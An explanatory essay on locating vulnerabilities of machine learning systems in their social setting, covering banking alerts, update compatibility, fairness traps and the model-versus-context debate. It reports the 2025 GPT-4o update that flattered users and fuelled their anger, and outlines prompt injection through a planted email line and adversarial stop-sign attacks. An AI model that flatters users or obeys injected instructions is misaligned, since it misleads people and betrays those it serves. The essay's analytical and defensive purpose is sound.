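# Mapping the vulnerabilities of machine learning systems in their social context

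## What counts as a vulnerability, and what counts as the system

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of receiving it from a programmer. Banks use it to look for money laundering, hospitals to predict which patients will return, and lenders to judge credit. When such software harms someone, the cause may lie in the learned rule, the data that reached the software later, the screen on which a clerk read the result, an office procedure, or the absence of anyone to hear a complaint. Mapping the vulnerabilities of a machine learning system in its social context means looking for weak points in all of these places, preferably before anyone is harmed. Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble lies outside the learned rule, partly because security engineers and safety engineers mean different things by "vulnerability" and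 different authors draw the boundary of "the system" in different places.

### One flagged transaction

In an invented but ordinary case, the owner of a small firm that imports tea receives €9,000 from abroad. Her bank must by law watch for money laundering, and a fixed rule in its software raises an alert because she has never had a payment from that country before. Rules like this raise more alerts than the staff can investigate, so a model trained on past alerts scores how likely each new one is to be worth investigating. Hers scores high. An analyst opens the alert, looks at the score and the facts that contributed most to it, and refers the owner for a fuller review. The bank restricts her account in the meantime, and she finds out when a payment to her supplier fails.

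Even if the model performed exactly as it did in testing, the customer may be innocent. A model that is right nine times in ten is wrong the tenth time, and what happens then depends on the people and procedures that come after it. There may also be a fault elsewhere in the process. The IT department, which owns the customer database, may have renumbered its business codes last month, so that tea importers now carry the code that used to mean currency dealers. The list of facts that contributed to the score may use labels that only a data scientist understands. The analyst may have stopped checking high scores because so many turned out right, an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Her manager may count alerts closed per hour. Another department may copy the flag into the customer's file, where a loan officer sees it a year later without the note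 that the review cleared the customer. Interviews at two Dutch banks have revealed real problems similar to some of these.

### Model, application, sociotechnical system

*AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026) describes a machine learning model as an algorithm that learns patterns from example data (the training data) and uses them to make predictions from new input. During training, the algorithm adjusts internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions match the examples well enough. In the strict sense, the model is only what this process produces, without its users or surroundings. The bank's model takes in a row of numbers about a payment and outputs a number such as 0.83.

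A score of 0.83 has no effect until software fetches the row, compares the score with a threshold and puts an alert on a screen. The model, this software, the data pipeline and the interface together make up the application.

Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in different terms in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, the report of a workshop of security and machine learning specialists. They use "AI model" for only the parameters that training produces, and "AI system" for the model plus preprocessing software, physical sensors, logical rules and hardware. The analyst and her manager are outside this system. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, use "AI system" more broadly, and count a change to the way people oversee the software as an update to the system. Readers therefore need to check what each paper includes in "system".

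A sociotechnical system is wider still. It consists of technology, people and institutions (laws, rules, customs) whose interactions produce an outcome. In the example, it includes the anti-money-laundering law, the target for closed alerts, the analyst, the review department and the customer, none of which restricted the account on its own.

Somebody has to choose the system boundary, the line between what an analysis includes and what it leaves out, and that choice partly determines which vulnerabilities anyone can find. If a team draws the boundary tightly around the model, it can run thousands of test cases in an hour, but it will never find the problem with the renumbered business codes, because the model correctly processes the code it receives. A wider boundary would include the renumbering, but the team would then have to decide whether to include the loan officer, the foreign bank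 and the legislature too.

### The security meaning and the safety meaning

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit. The US National Vulnerability Database, which the standards institute NIST maintains, uses the narrowest definition. According to NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), every entry has an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme and meets that programme's definition: a weakness in the computational logic of software or hardware that, when exploited, damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The identifier links the weakness to particular versions of a program, so two companies can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The vendor usually fixes the flaw by changing the code, and the problem is largely resolved once administrators install the corrected version.

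Many people in security use the word more loosely, to cover more than flaws in code. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* collects more than a dozen definitions from official publications. Several extend to security procedures and internal controls, some include weaknesses that people trigger by accident, and one is simply "the inability to withstand adversity". CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, says vulnerabilities can arise at any point from design to deployment. Musser and colleagues use a CERT guide's definition, under which a vulnerability is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, and its causes may include design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment.

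Musser and colleagues also explain why the routine of recording and patching vulnerabilities suits machine learning poorly. A model's weaknesses generally come from how its training data and training algorithm interact, so its builders often cannot predict them before training is complete. Removing a weakness may mean retraining the whole model, which is expensive and may worsen its performance on ordinary inputs. If a company retrains constantly, a weakness can disappear when a version is replaced, leaving little to assign an identifier to. It is also often unclear what should count as a vulnerability. When a person in sunglasses defeats a face recognition system, they may be attacking it or just shielding their eyes from the sun. Musser and colleagues expect that organisations will more often keep systems with known weaknesses running and limit the damage, which puts part of the remedy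 outside the model.

The safety meaning of "vulnerability" comes from system safety, the engineering field that treats safety as a property of a whole system, maintained by control and feedback. Its accident theory is called STAMP, and the matching hazard analysis method is called STPA. Researchers who apply the field's ideas to machine learning use "vulnerability" for a potential shortcoming in an application or its setting that may become a hazard. A hazard is a system state that, together with worst-case surrounding conditions, leads to a loss. A loss is an outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, and it can occur without an attacker.

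In the example, the vulnerability is that the IT department can renumber business codes without telling the team that runs the model. It exists even when nobody renumbers anything. The hazard arises once somebody does, and the bank starts restricting accounts based on misread data. This may not hurt anyone yet, since a customer with money elsewhere may hardly notice. But if this is her only account and wages are due on Friday, the loss is that her employees go unpaid.

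It makes sense to separate hazard from loss because the bank cannot control when payday falls, but it can control whether it restricts accounts on bad data. It could require notice of database changes, check for sudden shifts in the codes, or give staff a quick way to lift a restriction. The definition of loss also matters. A bank that counts only undetected launderers and fines as losses would find no hazard here, because from its point of view a false alarm is just wasted work.

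The two meanings partly overlap. A launderer who learned about the renumbering could register under whichever code now scores low, which would make the same gap a vulnerability in the security sense. An analyst with too many alerts and too little time is a vulnerability in the safety sense, but her workload would not receive a CVE identifier.

### From experiment to operation

The lifecycle of an application begins with the decision to build it and ends with its retirement. Between these are three stages. In the experimental stage, a team gathers data, trains candidate models and compares them. In deployment, engineers connect the chosen model to the organisation's databases and daily processes. In operation, the model handles real cases while someone monitors its performance and sends it back for more training when performance drops. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation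 Systems and Logistics* (2026) instead lists eight stages: data collection, data engineering, training, model testing, release, deployment, monitoring and feedback. This finer division is useful for engineers, but it has no separate stage for the decision to build the application or for its retirement.

MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the set of practices and tools organisations use to build, release and monitor models. It grew out of DevOps, in which software developers work closely with the staff who keep the software running. *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) explains that MLOps adds steps ordinary software does not need, including data validation, model training and model monitoring. A major aim is automation, so engineers set up a pipeline that automatically checks each change (continuous integration) and delivers the changes that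 pass (continuous delivery). *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (2026) reviews practitioners' writing and collects guidelines from it, such as running training as an automated build job, adding automated quality checks to the pipeline, and trying each model in a staging environment before the live one. It also notes that full automation is not always necessary.

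Even the decision to retrain can be automatic. *Embedding the MLOps Lifecycle into OT Reference Models* (2025) lists new data, a change in the code and a scheduled date as triggers. Ferrario and Hatherley describe another, drift, which is a statistical change in the incoming data, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, since developers built the model. Monitoring software measures this change and, if it exceeds a threshold, alerts an engineer or starts a model update. In a bank that automated every step, a seasonal rise in foreign transfers could trigger an update on Monday evening, and the analyst would be working with a different model by Tuesday morning.

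### Why a new version can pass its test and fail its users

An automated release test typically runs the new version on past cases with known answers, counts how many it gets right, and passes it if the count meets a set standard. This is a small piece of assurance, which in engineering means using argument and evidence to give others justified confidence that a system meets stated requirements. The requirement here concerns predictions, so the test doesn't cover what the analyst has learned over a year about when to believe the old version.

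*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital after discharge. She has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. Her decisions about those patients may get worse even though the software has improved.

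To measure the problem, they define a compatibility score, which is the number of cases both versions get right divided by the number the old version got right. Suppose the old version is right on 80 cases out of 100 and the new one on 85. The new version gets the same number of cases right wherever its 15 errors fall, but the compatibility score depends on which cases it gets wrong. If all 15 are among the 20 that the old version also got wrong, the score is 80/80, or 1. If all 15 are among the 80 that the old version got right, the score is 65/80, or about 0.81.

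Bansal and colleagues then tested such an update on people. They hired online workers to sort objects in a game with an assistant that was right 80% of the time and erred on a recognisable kind of object, such as blue squares. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could also have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. With these payoffs, blind acceptance earns nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), while a worker who knows exactly when the assistant errs earns 3.2 cents per object. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better than before if the mistakes stayed within the familiar kind of object, but worse than workers who had received no update if the mistakes moved. Blind trust in the improved assistant earns only 1 cent per object, so a worker who had learned when the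 old assistant erred earns less with the new one until they learn its pattern of mistakes.

The game used random labels, so nobody could be an expert, and everyone learned the result immediately. A bank analyst can draw on her own expertise but may wait months to learn whether an alert was justified, so she could relearn faster or slower than the players did. The drop seems to be temporary. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes performance that falls after an update and returns to its earlier level as users adjust, but warns that they may adjust more slowly if they cannot tell what changed.

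Ordinary retraining can cause large shifts of this kind. When Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model of hospital deaths on 200 examples and then another on 5,000, the standard measure of performance rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was 0.40, meaning that the newer model failed on 60% of the cases the older one had got right. A pipeline could compute this score automatically, and the researchers show that penalizing new errors during training recovers some compatibility with little loss of accuracy. Engineering can therefore close part of the gap. However, the score treats every new error alike and does not identify which cases this particular doctor had stopped checking.

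Telling users about an update is difficult. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term *update opacity* for cases where people cannot understand why the same input now yields a different output. An engineer's record that overnight retraining shifted the model's weights does not help a loan officer, and a notice about every change would make the few important ones hard to spot. Users also do not reliably notice changes on their own. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites an earlier finding that people often keep their trust in a system after an update has made it worse. Some users do notice. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), a study of negative reviews of a chatbot app, found that dissatisfied users often compared the new version with an older one, though negative reviews alone cannot show how common such users were.

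In April 2025, a release review went wrong in a different way. OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI recounts in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that evaluations on prepared data and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results, though some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, relied on the good results, and began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. People took part throughout the review, so automation alone was not to blame, and here the model itself had become worse in a respect that no test measured. The setting had also changed. OpenAI writes that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not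 been a primary focus.

### Where the word "sociotechnical" comes from

The idea that a technical improvement can spoil a working arrangement is much older than machine learning. The term "sociotechnical" comes from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, whose researchers studied British coal mines after the Second World War. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth published an account of what happened when mines adopted the longwall method. According to a short summary, Psych Safety's *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, mechanised longwall work broke up the small, self-organising groups of miners on which both safety and productivity had depended. The Tavistock researchers concluded that designers should optimise the social and technical sides jointly, and *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* (2024) applies this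 lesson to AI.

The idea passed from the mines into the study of organisations and then of office computing, where Enid Mumford turned it into a design method in the 1980s. *People, IT, and Structuration (PIS)* (2026) traces this path and notes that the Tavistock researchers looked for the right fit between the social and technical parts, but had no mechanism to explain how the two go on changing each other. This gap makes their work harder to apply to software that retrains itself.

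The word entered the debate on fairness in machine learning around 2019, when critics objected that researchers were trying to make models fair while ignoring most of the context in which people would use them. It has since spread to generative AI. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that standard benchmarks test such models as isolated predictors, and that evaluators should study them together with the people and institutions around them.

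## Theory: whether vulnerabilities belong to the model or to its setting

Researchers who locate the vulnerabilities of machine learning in its setting may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that some vulnerabilities are visible only to someone who looks at the setting. A stronger claim is that the severity of every vulnerability depends on the setting. The strongest is that safety is not a property of models at all. People sometimes argue for one of these claims and conclude another, although they need very different support. One good example is enough to establish the first, and one counterexample would refute the second. Someone could also accept both of those claims and still hold that many important flaws are in the model, just as a weak bolt is itself flawed even though the damage depends on what it was holding up.

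### What disappears when the analyst looks only at the model

The best-known argument for context comes from research on fairness. Computer scientists learn abstraction in their first course. They treat a system as a box, describe its inputs and outputs, and ignore the rest. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that fairness researchers drew the box around the model and left out the courts and employers that use it. They see fairness as a property of social and legal systems such as criminal justice. Because a model is only one part of such a system, they argue that calling it fair without reference to any setting is a category error, and they describe five traps that follow from this error.

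The *framing trap* is a failure to model the whole system over which fairness is supposed to hold. Some American courts use software that scores the risk that a defendant will fail to appear for a hearing, and the judge then decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. A vendor might guarantee that, at certain thresholds, the treatment of racial groups will differ by no more than a few percent. This guarantee depends on judges following the score, which they do inconsistently. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 20% of defendants in each of two groups, and the judge overrules half of these recommendations in one group and none in the other. The court then detains 10% of one group and 20% of the other, even though the tool recommended detention at the same rate for both.

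In the *portability trap*, a team moves a tool from the social context it was designed for into a different one. Programmers admire reusable code, and machine learning encourages reuse because the same kind of classifier can predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work. Methods exist for adapting a model to new data, but Selbst and colleagues object that these treat a new context as only a statistical shift. They draw a comparison with French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa, which the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied. The engineers had considered different electrical standards but not how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity.

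The *formalism trap* is to treat a mathematical definition of fairness as its full meaning. When journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, had unequal error rates between groups, its maker Northpointe replied that the score was equally accurate across groups. Mathematics cannot settle which definition a court should adopt, because the choice depends on how each kind of error affects people. A résumé screen that wrongly passes a candidate leads to an unnecessary interview, but a risk score that wrongly marks a defendant as dangerous may keep him in jail. Definitions based on outcomes also leave out procedure, which matters in law. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal, though the outcome is the same.

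People fall into the *ripple effect trap* when they overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of those around it. A judge who sees a score before deciding may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion by a private company. At sentencing, a dangerousness score can give locking up dangerous people priority over rehabilitation and the other purposes of punishment, simply because that aim comes with a number. Selbst and colleagues also cite a study of two otherwise identical hospitals, where new CT scanners became a resource in an existing power struggle between radiologists and technicians.

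The *solutionism trap* is to forget that the best remedy may not involve technology. If defendants miss hearings mainly because they are poor, a better forecast of who will miss a hearing does not address the cause. A team that starts with the model and gradually considers more of its setting may well improve the model, but it never considers whether to build one.

These examples are more than enough to establish the modest claim. They don't show how common such failures are, because the paper is a conceptual argument that draws on case studies and doesn't measure frequency. It is also about fairness, which is unusually bound up with law and politics. The framing and ripple effect traps seem to apply easily to safety, because they only require people to respond to the model's output. The formalism trap applies less well, because people disagree far more about what a fair criminal sentence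 is than about whether a car should have stopped at a stop sign.

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) argue in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that vulnerabilities arise where a software system meets its environment. A system can therefore acquire new vulnerabilities without any change to its software. Just as buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities until aeroplanes were invented, machine learning systems had no vulnerability involving stickers on stop signs until self-driving cars appeared. A classifier that misreads a sign with a sticker on it is harmless in a laboratory, but in a car the same mistake can send the passengers through a junction without stopping.

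A defender of the model-centred view could instead say that the classifier was always disposed to misread signs with stickers, whether or not it was in a car, just as glass is fragile even while it stands on the shelf. Both descriptions fit the facts, but they suggest different actions. Researchers can discover the disposition in a laboratory years before any car uses the classifier, but nobody can list the danger to passengers until they have imagined the classifier in a car.

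### How much context to include

If context matters, an analyst has to decide how much of it to include. Selbst and colleagues admit that designing for every social circumstance is impossible, and suggest drawing the boundary to include at least one technical element and one social one. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, want to go further. They treat society as a complex adaptive system, one whose many parts change as they react to each other. Nobody inside such a system sees all of it, so product managers, designers and affected people each have an incomplete theory of what causes the problem the software is supposed to solve. Martin and colleagues propose that these people build a shared causal model. This helps a team decide whom to ask, but not when to stop adding context.

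De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, offer a criterion. They accept that abstraction is necessary, since organisations work only if each person can do a job without knowing every detail of everyone else's. A *misabstraction* is a representation that omits critical contextual information and so becomes problematic when someone puts it back into the setting it was made for. To find one, the analyst works through five items:

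1. the frame in which the omission occurs, which may be algorithmic, operational, organisational or institutional;
2. the contextual factor that the designers left out;
3. the resulting mismatch between the place of design and the place of use;
4. the limitation this produces in the finished tool;
5. the consequence, including any effects in other frames.

They tried the method on tender documents from UWV, the Dutch public employment service, which wanted a supplier to build software that matches jobseekers to work by their skills. In the algorithmic frame, the documents set no accuracy measure or minimum standard, so a supplier could meet the specification with a system that gave useless recommendations or worked much better for some groups than for others. In the operational frame, caseworkers could send the supplier feedback on the matches, but it was unclear whether they would be able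 to see why the system had made them. An organisational gap was that jobseekers had no route to complain about the system. In the institutional frame, the tender cited data protection law but omitted anti-discrimination law.

These are predictions, because nobody had built the system yet. Some of the omissions may prove harmless, and de Troya and colleagues acknowledge that UWV might already have a complaints procedure that the tender didn't mention. It is easy to see which omission was critical after a failure, but beforehand an analyst has to rely on experience with similar systems. De Troya and colleagues, for example, drew on earlier research about hiring software. Still, the method found specific omissions that a buyer could correct before signing a contract. One was that the buyer had not asked for any test of the model, so studying the setting also drew attention to the model itself.

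### How the setting changes the damage

An example with invented figures makes the claim about severity easier to examine. Suppose a bank's model screens 100,000 customers for money laundering. It flags 90% of the launderers (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 95% of the innocent customers (its specificity).

The bank first applies the model to 100,000 high-risk customers, of whom 10% launder money. The model flags 9,000 of the 10,000 launderers and 4,500 of the 90,000 innocent customers, so 67% of its 13,500 flags are right. The bank then applies the model to 100,000 ordinary customers, of whom 0.5% launder money. The model flags 450 of the 500 launderers and 4,975 of the 99,500 innocent customers. Only 8% of these 5,425 flags are right, although the model, its sensitivity and its specificity are the same.

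An analyst reviews each flag before the bank restricts an account. For simplicity, assume that analysts never clear a real launderer. If they catch 80% of the false flags, the bank wrongly restricts 900 accounts in the high-risk group and 995 among ordinary customers. If they are rushed and catch only 20%, it wrongly restricts four times as many, 3,600 in the high-risk group and 3,980 among ordinary customers.

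Prevalence, the share of customers who launder money, hardly changes that number, but it greatly changes how many launderers the bank catches for each customer it wrongs. With careful analysts, the bank wrongs one customer for every ten launderers it catches in the high-risk group, but more than two for every launderer it catches among ordinary customers.

Now suppose that the developers raise the model's specificity to 99% and keep its sensitivity at 90%. False flags fall from 4,500 to 900 in the high-risk group and from 4,975 to 995 among ordinary customers. Those are the numbers that careful review achieved with the old model, and no analyst has looked at a single alert yet. The combinations are:

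| Specificity of the model | False flags that analysts catch | Wrongful restrictions at 10% prevalence | Wrongful restrictions at 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 3,600 | 3,980 |
| 95% | 80% | 900 | 995 |
| 99% | 20% | 720 | 796 |
| 99% | 80% | 180 | 199 |

Each figure in the last two columns is a product: innocent customers × (1 − specificity) × (1 − the share of false flags that analysts catch). Because the factors multiply, there is no natural way to assign a percentage of the harm to the model. For ordinary customers, the baseline is 3,980 wrongful restrictions. Better review alone would prevent 2,985 of them, and a better model alone would prevent 3,184. These add up to 6,169, which is more than the baseline total.

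The example simplifies what happens at a real bank. A specificity measured on one population may not hold in another, for instance if the model gives innocent importers higher scores than innocent pensioners. The bank can also raise specificity without improving the model by raising the score at which the software issues an alert, but it will then miss more launderers. The threshold is part of the application, whereas the ability to separate launderers from innocent customers is a property of the model. Prevalence may also affect how analysts work. When eleven flags in twelve are false, they might start dismissing alerts without reading them, and the example's assumption that they never clear a launderer would no longer hold.

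The same figures help explain the dispute over COMPAS. Suppose the two prevalences belong to two ethnic groups instead of two lists of customers. The model's error rates are identical for both groups, yet a flag is right 67% of the time in one and 8% in the other. In an argument about fairness, one side could accurately cite the equal error rates and the other the unequal reliability of the flags.

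Spring and colleagues found a similar dependence on context when they tried to rate the severity of a machine learning flaw with CVSS, the system security teams usually use to score ordinary flaws. Their example was vulnerability note VU#425163, in which CERT/CC warns about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a neural network's weights in small steps that reduce its errors. CVSS scores are based on the "reasonable worst case", which is hard to bound for an algorithm that developers can put into almost anything. Spring and colleagues considered an attacker who forces a car on autopilot into another lane, and arrived at 10.0, the maximum. They thought the score was probably unreasonable and suspected that the scoring system was at fault. The same flaw would be a nuisance in an app that sorts holiday photographs. CERT/CC likewise writes that the impact varies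 widely with the model's purpose and the systems it is part of.

For most vulnerabilities, an analyst who knows nothing about the setting can say little about how bad the consequences will be, but this is not true of every vulnerability. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, states the boldest version of the claim in its title but names two kinds of output that are a problem however they are used: AI-generated child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. The copyright example seems weaker, since a licence could make the same output lawful. The essay originally listed non-consensual intimate images too, but Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in the picture consented.

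### Whether a model can be safe on its own

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) defends the boldest claim from the standpoint of system safety. The paper replies to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI to which 96 experts contributed. That report defines the safety of an AI system mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs, and its definition of a system includes models, interfaces and filters but not the user. Dobbe objects that the experts confuse safety with reliability. An engineer can measure the reliability of a single component, but safety depends on how all the components, including people and procedures, work together in their environment.

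He supports this with two arguments from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. The first is that high reliability does not guarantee safety. Accidents can happen when every component works as specified, and people with malicious aims can use a very accurate face recognition system to persecute a group more effectively. The second is that a system can be safe without high reliability. Weather models used in aviation make mistakes, but crews receive real-time measurements and train for sudden changes, so a wrong forecast usually leads to financial losses rather than deaths.

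This is convincing as an analysis of the concept of safety. If safety means freedom from losses, a file of weights on a disk is neither safe nor unsafe. But a definition doesn't determine where people should spend their effort. In the banking example, specificity is an aspect of component reliability, and improving it prevented slightly more wrongful restrictions than improving review did. Dobbe accepts that reliability and safety are related but objects to treating evidence about one as proof of the other.

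Dobbe also relies on what Leveson calls the *curse of flexibility*. Software has no physical limit comparable to the strength of steel in bridge building, so developers keep adding functions and covering problems with more layers of software until the only limit left is what people can understand. According to Leveson, the worst problems arise when no one clearly understands what a program should do or must avoid doing. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case, since companies offer them for a very wide range of uses and their own developers cannot explain how they work inside. Other firms then build products on top of them, which further separates the programmers from the people who know the setting. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that in many safety-critical settings it would make more sense to use simpler models or none.

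This part of the argument seems inconsistent with the rest. Generality and inscrutability are features of the model, so they are present in every hospital and bank that adopts it. If they make a model unsuitable for safety-critical work, someone can identify an important weakness without visiting each hospital. Dobbe could fairly answer that a model is too flexible only in relation to safety-critical use, which makes context relevant again. But "safety-critical use" describes a context in much less detail than his own method would require. It may be more defensible to say that knowledge of the model alone can sometimes rule out a whole class of uses, but approving it for even one use requires knowledge of the setting.

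Narayanan and Kapoor defend their slogan with a different argument. They write mainly about misuse, and their argument depends on information the model lacks. Suppose someone asks a language model for an email that tells an employee about an urgent deadline and invites her to open an attachment. This could be an ordinary office email or a phishing attack. Only the attachment distinguishes the two, and it is not in the request, so better training would not help. A developer could prevent the attack only by making the model refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, to be where the attacks arrive.

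Narayanan and Kapoor make a more cautious claim than their essay's title suggests. They allow for exceptions, and say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and adversarial inputs. They think it makes sense to study the model when people rely too heavily on a flawed one for legal or medical advice. The phishing argument also depends on how little the attacker reveals. If someone asks a software agent to build a fake login page, write the email and send it to a list of employees, the request reveals the whole scheme, and the agent would have good grounds to refuse. The attacker could then divide the work between several models, so a refusal would make the attack harder but not impossible.

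In a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor do not quite make such a statement, since they write that testing and aligning models is not useless. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the wording of their headline. The rest is about how much of the remedy should go into the model, which differs from one weakness to another.

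### Weaknesses that travel with the model

The CERT/CC note describes one of the clearest candidates for a vulnerability of the model. Attackers who can influence the inputs to a classifier trained by gradient descent can force it to make mistakes of their choosing. Suppose a simplified classifier multiplies each of 1,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the total. Each change lowers it by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 1, which may be enough that the classifier no longer reports a stop sign. Neural networks are far more complicated, but an attacker can use the same calculation that guides their training to find which way to change each pixel. Spring and colleagues add that attackers can often succeed without knowing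 the weights, by sending the model inputs and studying its outputs.

One way to decide where such a flaw belongs is to apply the rules for assigning CVE identifiers, which depend on whether anyone can implement the function securely. Computer arithmetic with decimals produces known errors, but programmers know how to handle them, so each program that handles them badly gets its own identifier. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so under the rules a single identifier would cover the algorithm, and every system that used it would inherit the flaw. Several of the researchers and CERT/CC's analysts preferred to treat the problem as a general category of weakness, partly because nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody is responsible for fixing it.

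The practical test behind these rules is to ask what somebody would have to change to remove the weakness. To stop a car from misreading altered signs, engineers have to change the classifier or add another source of information, since nobody can keep stickers off every sign. A bank whose database department renumbers business codes without warning has to change a procedure, because retraining the model would help only until the next renumbering. The test doesn't always give a single answer, as the screening example shows, but it is more useful than asking where a vulnerability "really" is.

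Copying a model spreads its weaknesses. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) describes research on Android apps that used TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones. More than 87% of these apps were structurally similar, and an attack succeeded on all ten that the researchers chose as representative. Ten apps is a small sample, and a successful attack on a classifier need not hurt anyone. Still, someone who studied each app in its own setting could easily have missed the shared weakness.

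Language models have a weakness of this kind too. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is supposed to process as data. For example, a customer's email might contain a line telling a bank's assistant to forward account details to a stranger. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that developers try to mark some text as instructions and other text as data, but that the underlying technology does not distinguish between the two. The NCSC compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but the NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable" and does not expect a complete fix.

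Both sides can use this statement. It places the weakness in the model, so every application built on the model will inherit it. Yet the NCSC puts much of the remedy in the surrounding system. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's advice to reduce the risk and the impact, and to consider whether language models suit a task if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The bank, for example, could let its assistant read emails but not send account details. The model would be just as easy to confuse, but this trick could no longer make the assistant send those details.

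Sometimes the remedy is also in the model. One of OpenAI's GPT-4o updates flattered users in all kinds of conversations, so OpenAI withdrew it. A company using the model for customer service could perhaps have filtered out some of the flattery, but it would have been odd to ask every company to do so separately.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to describe as vulnerabilities, because they are abilities rather than shortcomings. They could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or working with pathogens, but a security team may want a model because it can find flaws in software. Narayanan and Kapoor used this point to argue against model-level safeguards. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary biology, they said, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. They also argued that information about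 pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing the organisms and spreading them.

Whether a model can help with those hard parts depends on the model itself, and the answer can change with each new version even if laboratories and laws stay the same, so a judgement from early 2024 cannot settle the question for later models. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this, since they recommend that testers use models to build realistic attacks and give early warning of what attackers will be able to do. They want the results to guide defences outside the model, but the tests first measure what the model can do.

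The case for studying the model is strongest when its developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download them, train the model further and use it privately. The developer cannot interview the users, inspect their procedures or find out what other software they have connected to the model. A hospital that adopts the model can still map its own setting, but nobody can map all the settings, and people who intend harm will not disclose theirs. The developer's main chance to act is before release, when the main thing it can study is the model.

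Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this does not by itself justify restricting open models. If defences have to be outside the model anyway, open and closed release may differ less than people suppose. They ask for an estimate of marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technology. With colleagues, they judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws but substantial risk in the creation of non-consensual intimate images. They also acknowledge that a company running a closed model can monitor how customers use it and suspend an account after seeing hundreds of suspicious requests. Publishing the weights gives up that safeguard, which is part of the model's setting. An estimate of marginal risk therefore needs evidence about both what the model can do and which defences will still work once its developer has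 lost control of it.

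## Literature reviews: lists of weaknesses across the lifecycle

A team that agrees to look beyond the model still needs to know what to look for. Several researchers have collected the weaknesses described in published work and sorted them into lists. A bank can use such a list to avoid overlooking a weakness that somebody else has already found, though the list doesn't show which weaknesses the bank's own system has.

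*Guiding the specification of sociotechnical Machine Learning systems* (Wolters, 2022), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, collects 24 vulnerabilities and groups them into eight "dimensions", meaning the aspects of a sociotechnical system in which vulnerabilities arise. Wolters wrote it under Roel Dobbe's supervision during an internship at Deeploy, which makes software for deploying and monitoring models.

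### From 24 publications to eight dimensions

Wolters chose an integrative review, in which the researcher picks representative work from several fields and combines it into a new framework. She searched the Scopus database without fixed criteria, whereas researchers doing a systematic review fix their search terms and selection criteria in advance so that others can repeat the search. She names the 24 works she used. The number of vulnerabilities is also 24 by coincidence, since some works supplied several vulnerabilities and some vulnerabilities draw on several works.

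Seven of the works are about fairness and three are about explaining what models do. Others deal with human judgement, MLOps and safety engineering. Some are not about machine learning, such as a 1998 paper on confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already believes. Including them makes sense because people worked with automated systems for decades before those systems began to learn from data.

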